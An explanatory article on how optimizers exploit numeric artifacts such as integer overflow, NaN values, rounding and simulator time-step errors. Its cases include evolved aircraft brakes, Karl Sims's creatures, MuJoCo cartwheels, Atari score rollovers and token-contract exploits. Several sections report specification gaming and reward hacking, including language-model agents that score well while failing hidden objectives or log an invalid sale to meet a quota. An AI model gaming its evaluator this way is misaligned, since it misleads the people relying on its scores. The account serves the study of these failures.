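# Rounding, precision and numeric edge cases as exploits found by optimizing agents

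## How computers store numbers and why optimizers find the errors

A computer stores each number in a fixed amount of memory, so a program's arithmetic can differ from the mathematics its designers intended. Each such difference is a numeric artifact. Most are far too small to notice, but a few are large, and an optimizer can end up relying on them. An optimizer is a process that searches for high scores, such as an evolutionary algorithm, a trained model, an AI agent (a language model that works in a loop with tools to reach a goal) or a person with a search program. The evaluator is the program that checks and scores the optimizer's proposals.

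In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the best scorers of each generation, to design a brake controller for simulated aircraft landing on a carrier. Near-perfect scores appeared almost at once. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that the controllers were producing forces too large for the simulator to store, and the simulator recorded them as zero, as if the aircraft had stopped perfectly gently.

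### Integers, money amounts and floating-point numbers

The simplest format is the fixed-width integer. Eight bits (binary digits) have 256 possible patterns, enough for the whole numbers from 0 to 255. Adding 1 to a counter that holds 255 should give 256, but that needs a ninth bit. Many systems drop the extra bit, so the counter reads 0. Subtracting 1 from 0 on these systems gives 255, so a balance that should be −1 can become the largest the format can hold. Wider integers have the same problem at a higher limit, which is 4,294,967,295 for a 32-bit counter of this kind.

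Software that handles money often uses integers too, with an agreed unit such as the cent, so a balance of $10.00 is stored as 1,000. Programmers call this a fixed-point format because the decimal point always sits in the same place. Addition and subtraction are exact as long as the result fits, but division can leave a remainder. Splitting 1,000 cents three ways with integer division gives 333 cents each, or 999 in total, and drops one cent. The hardware is working correctly, but somebody has to decide where that cent goes, and a programmer may make that decision without noticing.

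Scientific software, games and neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, the binary version of scientific notation. *Floating-point arithmetic* (2023), a survey by Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, defines these as numbers of the form M × 2^(e − p + 1), where M is an integer of at most p bits that holds the significant digits, and e is an exponent that sets the scale. The usual 64-bit format, double precision, has p = 53.

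Many ordinary decimal numbers do not fit this form. One tenth has no finite binary expansion, just as one third has no finite decimal one. According to *Floating-Point Arithmetic*, a tutorial in the documentation for the Python programming language, the machine instead stores 3,602,879,701,896,397 / 2^55, or about 0.1000000000000000056. The stored value for 0.2 is exactly twice that. The exact sum of the two stored values falls halfway between two neighbouring double-precision numbers, the lower of which is the stored value for 0.3. The standard rule for ties is to round to the neighbour whose M is even, which here is the upper one. The program therefore prints 0.30000000000000004, the result given in the Python documentation, and a test of whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3 returns false.

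The gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Around a number t, the gap is 2^(k − p + 1), where 2^k is the largest power of two that does not exceed t. Very close to zero, the gap stops shrinking. One billion lies between 2^29 and 2^30, so in the 32-bit format, where p = 24, the gap is 2^6, or 64. The table shows the same calculation for four formats, using the parameters in Boldo and colleagues' survey.

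| Format | p | Gap just above 1 | Gap near one billion | Largest finite value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit (double precision) | 53 | 2^−52, about 0.0000000000000002 | 2^−23, about 0.0000001 | 1.8 × 10^308 |
| 32-bit (single precision) | 24 | 2^−23, about 0.0000001 | 64 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 2^−7, about 0.008 | 4,194,304 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| 16-bit (binary16) | 11 | 2^−10, about 0.001 | out of range | 65,504 |

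Near one billion, the numbers that the 32-bit format can store are 64 apart. If a program keeps a running total of one billion in this format and adds 1, the result rounds back to one billion, even if the program repeats the addition a million times. Neural network training uses small formats like those in the last two rows for speed. Boldo and colleagues warn that overflow and total loss of accuracy, which are fairly rare in double precision, can happen very quickly in these formats.

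### Overflow, rounding and the other sources of error

Overflow occurs when a result is too large for its storage. An integer usually wraps around, as the 8-bit counter did. A floating-point result normally becomes a special value, infinity, though some systems stop the program instead. An intermediate step can overflow even when the final answer would fit. Boldo and colleagues give the example of a right triangle with sides of 1.5 × 2^511 and 2^512, whose longest side, 5 × 2^510, fits in double precision. The textbook formula squares the sides first, and the square of 2^512 overflows, so the program returns infinity.

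Underflow is the same problem at the other end of the range, where a nonzero result is too close to zero for the format to hold at full precision and may become zero. For a tiny enough triangle, the textbook formula returns a longest side of length 0. Operations with no meaningful answer, such as 0/0, return a special value called NaN, short for "not a number". Nearly every later calculation that uses a NaN also returns NaN.

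Rounding error is the difference between the true result and the nearby storable number that replaces it. In double precision, a single operation is off by at most one part in 2^53 (about nine quadrillion), but later operations can magnify that error. *Mathematically-Guided Detection of Floating-Point Errors* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of sin(x) − 0.4 at x = 0.411516846067. At that point, sin(x) is less than half a trillionth below 0.4, so the two numbers agree to roughly twelve digits. Subtracting them cancels the shared digits and leaves only the last few, which contain the rounding error. The relative error grows by a factor of about 900 billion, called the condition number, and a result that appears to have sixteen correct digits has only about four.

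Discretization error arises when a program computes a continuous process in finite steps, and it would remain even if the arithmetic were perfect. For example, an object that falls from rest and gains 10 metres per second of speed every second has fallen 5 metres after one second. A simple simulator might compute that second in two half-second steps, moving the object in each step at the speed it had when the step began. In the first step the object does not move, because its starting speed is zero. In the second it moves at 5 metres per second for half a second, so the total is 2.5 metres. Ten steps give 4.5 metres, and more steps get closer to 5 but require more computing.

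Because small errors are unavoidable, an evaluator that required exact equality would reject correct work. Programmers therefore set a tolerance, the largest error the evaluator will accept. Python's comparison function isclose, for example, treats 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 as equal to 0.3. By default it accepts differences of up to one part in a billion, which is millions of times larger than the rounding error of a single operation. Any answer within the tolerance passes, however it was produced. Programs that grade AI-written code also use tolerances.

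The last term, rounding direction, is the choice between rounding up, down or to the nearest unit. In physics this choice mostly affects accuracy, but with money it also determines who gets the remainder. If a bank splits 1,000 cents three ways and rounds down, it keeps a cent. If it rounds up, it pays out 1,002 cents and loses two. Rounding to the nearest unit also requires a rule for values exactly halfway between two units. The floating-point default rounds these ties to the even neighbour, which is up about as often as down. Boldo and colleagues note that accounting uses a rule that rounds ties away from zero, which biases sums of numbers that all have the same sign. A fraction of a cent is negligible in one payment, but it can add up where payments are automatic and cheap to repeat, as with smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move assets without a person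 approving each step.

### Why a search finds what testing misses

Programmers mostly test numeric code on the inputs they expect, and it usually works on those. For a function of a single 32-bit number, Boldo and colleagues recommend checking every possible input, about 4.3 billion of them. Double precision has too many possible inputs for this. Tan and colleagues describe a function from a standard scientific library that has large errors on some inputs between −100 and 100. An existing error-hunting tool tested about 2,860 points in that interval and found none of them, and running it roughly a hundred times longer did not help. The interval contains about nine billion billion double-precision numbers, and the inputs that cause large errors occupy a very narrow part of it.

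Standard analyses of rounding error have a similar gap. They treat the errors as random, as Polinski, Kotwasinski and Dinda point out in *Classical and Novel Attacks on Scientific Applications* (2025), and do not consider the case in which someone chooses inputs to maximize the damage. An optimizer's inputs are not random either, even if the optimizer is not trying to cause damage.

A toy example shows the effect. Suppose an evaluator scores a machine setting x, a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the true quality of a setting is

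Q(x) = 100 − |x − 400| / 10.

The best setting is 400, where quality is 100, and quality falls by 0.1 for each step away from it. The evaluator computes quality correctly at 999 of the settings, but at setting 777 an overflow makes it record 1,000 instead of the true value, 62.3.

A tester who tries twenty settings at random has a 2% chance of including 777. Averaged over all the settings, the fault shifts the score by less than one point, so the evaluator looks excellent. An optimizer instead starts at a random setting, moves repeatedly to the higher-scoring neighbour, and stops when neither neighbour is better. Climbs that start at 775 or below end at 400, as the designers intended. The other 225 of the 1,000 starting points all lead to 777, in most cases because the climb reaches the fault on its way to 400. If the optimizer makes twenty climbs and keeps the best result, it returns 777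 more than 99% of the time.

Part of this advantage comes from volume, since twenty climbs compute a few thousand scores. But a tester who wanted to check a few thousand settings would also need the right answer for each. Tools of the kind Tan and colleagues discuss often get right answers by rerunning the program in higher precision, which can take over a hundred times as long. The optimizer doesn't need right answers because it only compares scores and keeps the highest, so it keeps an absurdly high score when it finds one.

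Statisticians know a milder form of this problem as the optimizer's curse. When measurements contain noise, the candidate with the best score is probably worse than its score indicates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this overstatement. If the noise is well behaved, the overstatement grows slowly as the search widens. For example, when half of the variance among scores is noise, the best score among ten candidates overstates that candidate's quality by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, and the best among a thousand by about 1.6.

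*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and finds that the damage depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the link between the measure and the goal weakens only slowly as the measure rises, but if very large errors are more common, as under a power law, the link can reverse, and raising the measure then makes the real outcome worse. Numeric artifacts look closer to the power-law case, because nearly all of them are around one part in 10^16 but a few, such as a counter that wraps, are as large as the format's whole range.

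Number formats produce large errors at very large values, very small values and near-perfect cancellations, which designers rarely test. Optimization can reach these cases by leaving the range where the measure and the goal agreed. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this "extremal Goodhart". An experiment by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber shows the same effect without any arithmetic error. They trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom, and it learned to move in a way that made the monsters' fireballs fizzle out, which does not happen in the real game. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Dharna, Lu and colleagues quote the researchers' explanation that such an agent tends to visit states "where the model is wrong".

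A search does not always succeed. In the toy example, a climb that starts at 300 never comes near 777. Tan and colleagues argue that evolutionary search is poorly suited to very narrow floating-point faults, because it can pass close to one without any signal that it is near. Their own method gets a signal from the slope of the function. Since sin(x) − 0.4 goes wrong near the solution of sin(x) = 0.4, they solve that equation with Newton's method, which follows the slope toward the point where the curve crosses zero. In tests on 88 programs, their method found 89 bugs in 44 of them, while the best earlier tool found 48 bugs in 29. An optimizer is most likely to find a fault when the faulty region is wide, when the scores around it lead toward it, or when the optimizer can make an enormous number of attempts.

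### Specification gaming

AI researchers call what the brake controllers did specification gaming, though many use the term reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of the paper's examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over.

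It still happens with current language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) turned classic safety tests into text tasks and found that models, with no special training, earned high visible scores while doing worse on a hidden safety objective. Training them further on the visible score widened the gap. In one of the eight settings in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), the unwanted behaviour is to reach a sales quota by logging an invalid sale. These loopholes are in the rules of the task, not its arithmetic, so they are evidence that models will exploit a loophole but only indirect evidence that they can find a numeric one.

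Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward itself is flawed. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game circled a lagoon collecting points and never finished the race. The points were counted correctly but were a poor measure of winning. In the second, the reward is reasonable, but a bug or omission in the environment lets the agent avoid the challenge. Numeric exploits are mostly of this second kind. Rewarding low stress on the aircraft was sensible, but the arithmetic that computed the stress was faulty. Tolerances could fall under either kind, because a person chose how much error to accept and may have chosen badly.

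Krakovna and colleagues argue that the problem behind simulator bugs does not disappear in the real world. They describe it as a "failure of abstraction", a wrong assumption about how the system works that designers often don't realize they are making. Their example is a traffic-control task whose designers assume that the road network's software has no bugs. In a payment system, where the optimizer's score is money, designers leave the same kind of gap if they assume that dividing and rounding never create or lose a cent.

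## Overflow in simulators, games and token contracts

Whether an overflow wraps around, becomes infinity or stops the program depends on the kind of number, the programming language and sometimes the operation.

| Arithmetic | What happens when a result is too large |
|---|---|
| Unsigned integers in C; ordinary integers in Java | Wraps around |
| Standard floating-point numbers | Becomes infinity |
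| Integers in Solidity, the main language for smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, before version 0.8 (2020) | Wraps around |
| Integers in Solidity since version 0.8 | By default, stops and cancels the transaction |
| Integers in Move, the language of the Sui blockchain | Addition and multiplication stop; a left shift drops the top digits |
| Integers in Python | Takes more memory until none is left |

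A wrapped result is hard to notice because it looks like any other number. Infinity is easier to notice, but it can turn into NaN, for example when a program subtracts infinity from infinity. NaN is not greater than, less than or equal to any number, so a check that rejects a design if its force exceeds 360 will accept a force of NaN. A program that stops when a number overflows keeps bad values out of later calculations, but in a contest it may lose by stopping.

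### The aircraft brakes

Robert Feldt attributed the behavior of his 1997 evolved brake controllers to a cause other than overflow, although they are well known as a case of an optimizer exploiting it.

*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes evolving programs to stop aircraft on a runway. The later retelling moves the task to a carrier. An incoming aircraft hooked a cable attached to two drums of tape, and a computer set the brake pressure on the drums. After every 10 metres of cable was pulled out, the evolved program read the total length so far and the drum's rotation speed, then set the pressure for the next 10 metres. The aircraft weighed between 4,000 and 25,000 kilograms and arrived at 30 to 100 metres per second. The program had to stop each one near a target distance and within 335 metres. It also had to keep the force on the cable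 below 360 kilonewtons, the deceleration below 2.8 g, and the force on the hook below what the airframe could bear.

In Feldt's published runs, a simulator tested each program on 25 landings and added up penalties, so a perfect program would score zero. A program that let an aircraft run past 335 metres received at least 80% of the maximum penalty for overrunning. The rest of the penalty depended on the aircraft's speed at that point, so a program that had nearly stopped the aircraft received a smaller penalty than one that had hardly braked. The other requirements had similar penalties.

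Feldt expected a long search, so the early near-perfect scores, even for heavy bombers, looked suspicious. After finding no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, Feldt began to suspect the simulator. In a 2018 retelling titled "Floating Point Overflow Lands an Airplane", Lehman and colleagues attribute the scores to a force on the hook that rolled over to zero. But standard floating-point numbers don't roll over. A force that was too large would have become infinity, which should have earned a terrible score.

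An older account resolves the contradiction. Feldt (2002), in *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms*, wrote that the evolved programs returned NaN at a particular point in the simulation. The simulator did not handle that value correctly, and the programs reached their goal "without expending any energy". Feldt also co-authored the 2018 retelling with many others, but the 2002 account is much closer to the event. It also fits how floating-point numbers work in Java, the language of the simulator.

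Feldt does not explain how a NaN produced a perfect score. The simulator may have applied a penalty only when a force exceeded its limit, so that a force of NaN incurred no penalty. Overflow may still have helped to create the NaN. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) lists addition, subtraction, multiplication and division among the operations that every program could use, and some programs also had the exponential function. With these operations, a program could have produced a NaN by overflowing to infinity and then dividing one infinity by another, or just by dividing zero by zero.

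Feldt recalls that every program in the population was soon using the trick, and that tracing a single simulated landing made the cause obvious. Feldt fixed the simulator, reviewed it for other faults and started again. The new results were much less impressive. Feldt ran the search 80 times, evolving 1,000 programs for 200 generations in each run, and tested the best program from each run on 10,000 landings. On average these programs failed 13% of the landings, and the best of them failed 3.9%.

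In the doctoral thesis *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), Feldt concluded that the task had been too hard for the evolutionary algorithm. This makes the early scores look even stranger, since the first programs had apparently solved almost at once a problem that 200 generations could not solve legitimately. The 1998 paper warns that the evaluator must be free of errors because it judges every program, which makes it a "single point of failure". The experience also led Feldt to use evolutionary search to test software.

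### Tic-tac-toe, Atari and two famous game stories

Another program from 1997 won by crashing its opponents. Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. Lehman and colleagues report that one entry was an evolved neural network that chose its squares through output units with an exponential function. An input of 5 to such a unit gives an output of about 148, and an input of 12 gives about 163,000. The network could therefore choose squares extremely far away, and it evolved to do this at the start of the game, which won many games. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the distant move, ran out of memory, crashed and so forfeited.

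A board with 163,000 squares on each side has more than 26 billion squares, far more than an ordinary computer of 1997 could store individually. The coordinate itself was valid, but the opponents crashed because their programs used it to set how much memory to allocate. Their programmers probably hadn't imagined that another player would move so far away.

In some Atari games, by contrast, an overflow penalizes success. Researchers often train agents on these games with the Arcade Learning Environment, which connects a learning program to software that imitates the Atari console. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) explains that the reward at each step is typically the change in score since the previous frame. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, found that in Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender the score counter runs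 out of digits at one million points and returns to zero, which gives the agent a reward of about minus one million.

Suppose an agent has 999,900 points and earns 200 more. The counter rolls over to 100, so the reward is 100 − 999,900 = −999,800 when it should be +200. An agent trained to maximize its total reward would do best to stop scoring just short of a million. Many Atari agents are trained with every reward limited to between −1 and 1, which reduces this penalty to −1, but the reported score is still a million points too low. If one agent earns 1,050,000 points and another earns 60,000, the benchmark records 50,000 for the better agent and ranks it second.

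Toromanoff and colleagues list the rollover among several faults that could explain inconsistent results between papers. They also recommend dropping the usual 30-minute limit on a game, which would give strong agents more time to reach the rollover. Researchers found the fault while running benchmarks, and the agents gained nothing from it.

The score counter in the Atari game Q\*bert also rolls over, but the game's famous bug may have nothing to do with arithmetic. An evolutionary algorithm at the University of Freiburg found a way of completing the first level that kept the game from moving on to the second. The platforms blinked and the agent kept collecting points, "for a reason unknown to us", according to *Back to Basics* (2018). The agent scored nearly a million, compared with a previous best of about 24,000 by a learning program. Lehman and colleagues note that the bug made the game's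 counter, which stops at 99,999, roll over many times. The exploit was unreliable, and when the researchers ran the same trained network 30 times from different starting conditions, it scored low in 22 of the runs.

Human players have deliberately used integer wraparound in the 1996 Nintendo 64 game Super Mario 64. The game stores Mario's position as floating-point numbers, but the code that looks for floors and walls converts each coordinate to a 16-bit integer, which holds values from −32,768 to 32,767. The conversion keeps only the lowest 16 bits. If Mario is at 65,636, the code looks for a floor at 65,636 − 65,536 = 100. If it finds one, Mario can stand at 65,636 even though the screen shows nothing under him.

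The effect is an invisible copy of the level every 65,536 units, which players call a parallel universe. Reaching one takes far more speed than normal play allows. In a widely watched 2016 video, the player pannenkoek2012 explained how to collect one of the game's stars with as few jump-button presses as possible. The route goes through parallel universes, and Mario must first build up speed for twelve hours. People worked this out by studying the game in emulators, where they could advance it one frame at a time. They had chosen the goal themselves, and a machine search for the same goal would have had to get through those twelve hours before any benefit appeared.

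The best-known story of an overflow in a video game, about Gandhi in the strategy game Civilization (1991), seems to be false. According to the legend, the game gave Gandhi, the leader of India, an aggression rating of 1, and adopting democracy lowered a leader's rating by 2. In an unsigned 8-bit integer, the result would be 255 instead of −1, and Gandhi would become a nuclear warmonger. Sid Meier, who designed the game, denied this in a 2020 memoir and explained that the game did not store leaders' traits as unsigned numbers. Brian Reynolds, the lead designer of Civilization II, recalled that the original had only three levels of aggression and that Gandhi shared the lowest with about a third of the leaders. The developers of Civilization V later gave Gandhi a very high preference for nuclear weapons as a joke.

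### Token contracts and the Cetus theft

An integer overflow in a token contract can create money. In April 2018 someone exploited one in the contract for BeautyChain, a token on Ethereum. A function for sending the same amount to several people at once multiplied the amount by the number of recipients and checked that the sender had enough tokens to cover the total, but it did not check whether the multiplication had overflowed.

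An example with 8-bit integers, which can only hold values up to 255, shows the fault. Suppose a sender with 50 tokens asks to send 100 tokens to each of three people. The total should be 300, but the contract computes 300 − 256 = 44. The sender has enough tokens to cover 44, so the payment goes through. The contract takes 44 tokens from the sender and gives the recipients 300 in total. Real token contracts use 256-bit integers, whose limit is about 10^77. Ordinary payments are far below that limit, which helps to explain why ordinary use would not have exposed the fault. But the sender chooses the amount, and the contract did not reject amounts large enough to overflow.

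A similar fault turned up in the SmartMesh token within days. The sender set both the amount and a fee, and the contract added them before checking the sender's balance. The sum could wrap around, as the product had.

Gerard (2018), in *Smart contracts, stupid humans*, reports that PeckShield, a blockchain security company, noticed the transfers through an automatic scanner that flagged transactions involving unreasonably large numbers of tokens. Because the scanner examined transfers, in both cases it caught the exploit only after someone had used it. Gerard does not say who that was, or whether they found the fault by reading the code or with a program. He reproduces a message from the computer scientist Emin Gün Sirer, who had already warned about overflow in Solidity in July 2017.

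PeckShield found the multiplication fault in more than a dozen tokens and listed nine with the addition fault. Gerard blames programmers who copied one another's code. According to the US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2018-10299* (2018), the exchange OKEx suspended trading in BeautyChain on 22 April. OKEx then suspended every token built to the same Ethereum standard, and another exchange, Huobi Pro, did the same. SmartMesh planned to destroy the counterfeit tokens. Gerard gives no figure for the losses, which would be hard to calculate because tokens created from nothing are worth only what someone pays for them before the fault becomes public.

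Solidity's designers later made overflow stop a transaction by default, and Move does the same for addition and multiplication. This prevents the specific faults of 2018, but a left shift in Move can still lose digits without stopping the program. A left shift moves a number's binary digits to the left and fills the gap with zeros, which is a fast way to multiply by a power of two. Contracts that use fixed-point numbers often need it for scaling. On a six-digit decimal display, shifting 123,456 three places to the left should give 123,456,000, but the display only has room for 456,000.

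Cetus, a cryptocurrency exchange on the Sui blockchain, relied on an open-source library to catch overflows. The library checked whether a number was small enough before shifting it, but the check used the wrong threshold and let through some numbers that were too large. On 22 May 2025 an attacker used the error to steal about $223 million, according to BlockSec's *#1 Cetus Incident* (2026), which calls it the largest decentralized finance hack of 2025.

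The loss was so large because the error was in the calculation that sets how many tokens a depositor must pay for a claim on a Cetus trading pool's reserves. Losing the leading digits reduced that amount to almost nothing. Cetus explains in its incident report that the attacker obtained an artificially large claim for a minimal deposit, then withdrew the pools' reserves in repeated rounds. The withdrawals needed no further arithmetic error because the contract had already accepted the claim as valid.

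The code did check for overflow, so an auditor who asked only whether a check existed would have missed the error. Finding it required testing the check itself with numbers just above and below the point where overflow begins. Cetus attributes the theft to an attacker but does not explain how that person found the faulty check, so the case shows how much such a fault can cost, but not whether a search program would have found it.

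## Time-step errors in physics simulators

A physics simulator makes small errors even during ordinary motion, and an optimizer can find movements that make them accumulate. These errors are smaller than those caused by overflow, but they don't require a number to exceed the range of its format.

A physics simulator stores the position and velocity of every object. It computes the forces, moves everything forward by a short interval called the time step, and repeats. The simplest way to do this, Euler's method, assumes that velocities and forces stay constant during each step. It caused the discretization error in the earlier example, where an object fell 2.5 metres instead of 5. It also adds energy to objects that swing or vibrate.

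### Why Euler's method creates energy

Consider a weight on a spring with no friction. It should swing forever with the same energy. Let x be its distance from the rest position, v its velocity, m its mass and k the stiffness of the spring. The weight swings at a frequency w = √(k/m), in radians per second. With a time step of h, Euler's method gives

new x = x + hv

new v = v − hw²x.

The energy is E = ½mv² + ½kx². When the new values go into this formula, the terms that contain both x and v cancel, leaving

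new E = E × (1 + (wh)²).

*Symplectic integration methods* (Roussel, 2019) derives the same result using momentum instead of velocity. Since (wh)² is always positive, the energy rises at every step, whichever way the weight is moving. On a graph of wx against v, the true motion follows a circle, and the energy is proportional to the square of the radius. Each step of Euler's method follows a tangent to the circle, so it ends slightly outside the circle, where the energy is higher.

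| wh | Energy growth per step | Energy after 100 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 51 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 4.9 billion |

When wh is 0.1, the energy grows by about 170% over 100 steps, which cover just over one and a half full swings. With a time step one tenth as long, covering the same time takes 1,000 steps, and the energy grows by about 10%. Shorter steps reduce the error but require more computing. Durham University's lecture notes *Harmonic motion* point out that the energy increases at each step whatever the step size.

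The program can prevent the steady growth in energy by updating the position first, then using the new position to compute the force. Roussel shows that this method, called semi-implicit Euler, keeps E + ½hkxv exactly constant. The energy E still oscillates, but when wh is 0.1 it stays within about 5% of a fixed value. The extra accuracy requires almost no extra computation, because the program does the same arithmetic in a different order.

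### Sims's swimmers and Cheney's soft robots

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks, along with the small neural networks that moved their joints. Lehman and colleagues report that when Sims tried to evolve swimmers, the simulator first used Euler's method, which worked well for typical motion but could accumulate errors in faster motion. Some creatures evolved to exploit these errors by twitching small body parts quickly, which created energy that pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

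The spring formula may explain why small, fast parts worked so well. On the same spring, a part with a quarter of the mass swings twice as fast and gains energy at four times the rate per step. A limb moved by simulated muscles in water is more complicated than a spring, so the formula cannot give the size of the effect, but it does suggest that the error grows smoothly with speed. A creature that twitched a little would have swum slightly faster than its rivals, and its descendants could then improve on that. Evolution has no such gradual route to the very narrow floating-point faults that Tan and colleagues studied.

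Sims's published system used a more accurate method, which estimates its own error and adjusts the time step.

The creatures that Sims bred for jumping could launch themselves into the air by knocking the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to a bug in how the simulator detected and handled collisions, which may have had nothing to do with the time step. After Sims fixed these faults, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics.

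Collisions are a problem for simulators partly because many check for contact only once per step. An object moving at 2 metres per second travels 2 millimetres in a 1-millisecond step, but 4 centimetres in a 20-millisecond step. It can therefore be deep inside the floor before the simulator detects a collision and pushes it out. A real floor resists from the first moment of contact and returns no more energy than it took from the object. The simulated object entered the floor without losing any energy, so the push adds energy.

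The soft robots in *Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013) evolved to exploit time-step errors. Each robot was made of up to 1,000 small cubes, or cells. Some cells were soft, some were stiff, and some swelled and shrank in a regular rhythm to act as muscles. The basic score was the distance a robot travelled in ten of these cycles.

To save computing, the simulator treated bodies with more cells as less stable and simulated only those in shorter time steps, so a body's design determined how accurately it was tested. According to Lehman and colleagues, evolution reduced bodies to a few cells, which gave them long steps. The lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, the simulator pushed them out, and the resulting vibration moved the robots quickly across the ground.

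The researchers made three repairs:

- They increased the damping when a robot touched the ground, which absorbs some of the energy from the push.
- They raised the minimum size of a robot, which ruled out the tiny bodies.
- They changed the calculation of the time step so that robots sank less far into the ground.

### The cheetah that broke MuJoCo

The same thing can happen with widely used simulators. For years, the physics engine MuJoCo was a standard test for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. In its HalfCheetah task, the agent controls a simplified cheetah and earns reward for running to the right as fast as possible.

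*On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments with an agent that learns a model of the physics and plans its movements with it. Researchers often choose such an agent's many settings, such as how far ahead it plans, by hand, but Zhang and colleagues had a program choose them. One of their methods trained many agents together and regularly replaced the worst with altered copies of the best.

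Some of these agents learned to cartwheel. The five best reached an average score of around 50,000, compared with about 10,000 for agents that learned to run fast. Some cartwheeled so fast that the simulation stopped with an overflow error.

The cause of the error is unclear. Zhang and colleagues mention a bug in MuJoCo in one place, and in another a bug in the HalfCheetah task that let the forward speed rise to infinity. *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a later article by some of the same researchers, quotes a warning of the kind MuJoCo printed. The warning was that an acceleration was infinite, undefined or huge and that the simulation was unstable. A time step too long for such fast motion could produce this warning, but neither account traces the error to the time step.

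It is also unclear how much of the score came from faulty physics. Cartwheeling is physically possible, and the task rewarded speed without requiring the cheetah to stay on its feet. The overflow stopped the run, so it may have been a side effect of the high speed rather than the source of the score.

The search method affected whether agents found the cartwheel. One variant replaced agents that were doing badly with better ones from earlier in training. This removed agents that stumbled, but an agent had to fall over before it could learn to roll. Most agents trained this way ended with scores near 10,000.

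Lambert and colleagues saw the result as a problem with the benchmark and called for new simulators and tasks. Researchers had come to treat a high MuJoCo score as a substitute for good performance in the real world.

In another MuJoCo case, solid objects passed through each other. Dharna and colleagues recount how agents trained to play hide-and-seek learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle, so that it went through the wall and the seekers could no longer use it. The seekers also learned to ride on top of boxes, but this was possible because the designers let agents push themselves along without touching the ground, not because of an arithmetic error.

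### Robot training in 2025 and 2026

Robot researchers now often run both the simulation and the training on graphics processors. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that one such system, Isaac Gym, is 100 to 1,000 times faster than simulation on a conventional processor. At that speed, a four-legged robot can learn to walk in minutes. The survey also warns that reinforcement learning can favor controllers that exploit numeric artifacts. Faster simulation may make this more likely because the optimizer gets more attempts.

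*Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025) describes training simulated humanoids to copy human movements, with two penalties in the reward "to discourage exploiting simulator physics". This suggests that the researchers either saw such exploits or expected them. They also found a bug in Isaac Gym that made robots in supposedly separate simulations collide. The bug used up memory and slowed training, but there is no sign that the robots gained from it.

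A fault in PhysX, another widely used physics engine, mostly lowered robots' scores. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

The cause was a badly chosen threshold. PhysX uses triangles to measure the distance between two shapes, and it treats very small triangles as having no area. In the version the benchmark used, the cutoff was equivalent to about 1.7 square centimetres, large enough to affect pieces of the basket's thin wall. PhysX therefore reported that the can overlapped the wall by about 21 millimetres when the two were not touching. It then removed the whole overlap in one step. Moving 21.5 millimetres in 4 milliseconds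 takes a speed of 5.4 metres per second, so the false overlap caused a violent throw. By the same arithmetic, a shorter time step could have made the throw faster. A later version of PhysX cut the threshold to the equivalent of about 0.06 square millimetres, and when tested on 20 of the false contacts, it reported none of them.

The benchmark's own scripted demonstrations also triggered the fault, and the robots had not learned to cause it. On five tasks that involved putting objects into containers, 40 of one robot controller's 44 failures included a sudden jump of this kind. With the threshold corrected, the controller succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts, compared with 89 before.

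But the fault sometimes helped the controller succeed. In 19 of its successful attempts on these tasks, an object also shot away, and in some of them it landed back in the container. When Zhou and colleagues replayed these 19 attempts with the throw suppressed, 10 failed. An agent trained to maximize this benchmark's score would therefore have received some of its reward for lucky throws.

Other researchers replace the physics engine with a neural network that predicts what will happen next, as in the imitation of Doom described earlier. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) rebuilt such simulators from 10,000 rows of recorded data on a four-legged robot, none of which included a fall. The simulators were accurate on recordings they had not seen but almost never predicted a fall. Controllers trained inside single-network versions fell in at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes,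 then in all 80 episodes when tested with actual physics. Their movements had gone far outside the recorded data, where the network had little basis for its predictions. These errors came from missing data rather than the time step, but the optimizer exploited them in much the same way.

### Useful debugging or wasted work

Lehman and colleagues call such exploits "unintended debugging". They argue that the exploits, though sometimes frustrating, can help the research by exposing faults that would otherwise stay in the simulator. Both Sims and Cheney ended up with better simulators. Sims was less enthusiastic in 1994, describing this as a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, though not necessarily the most practical one.

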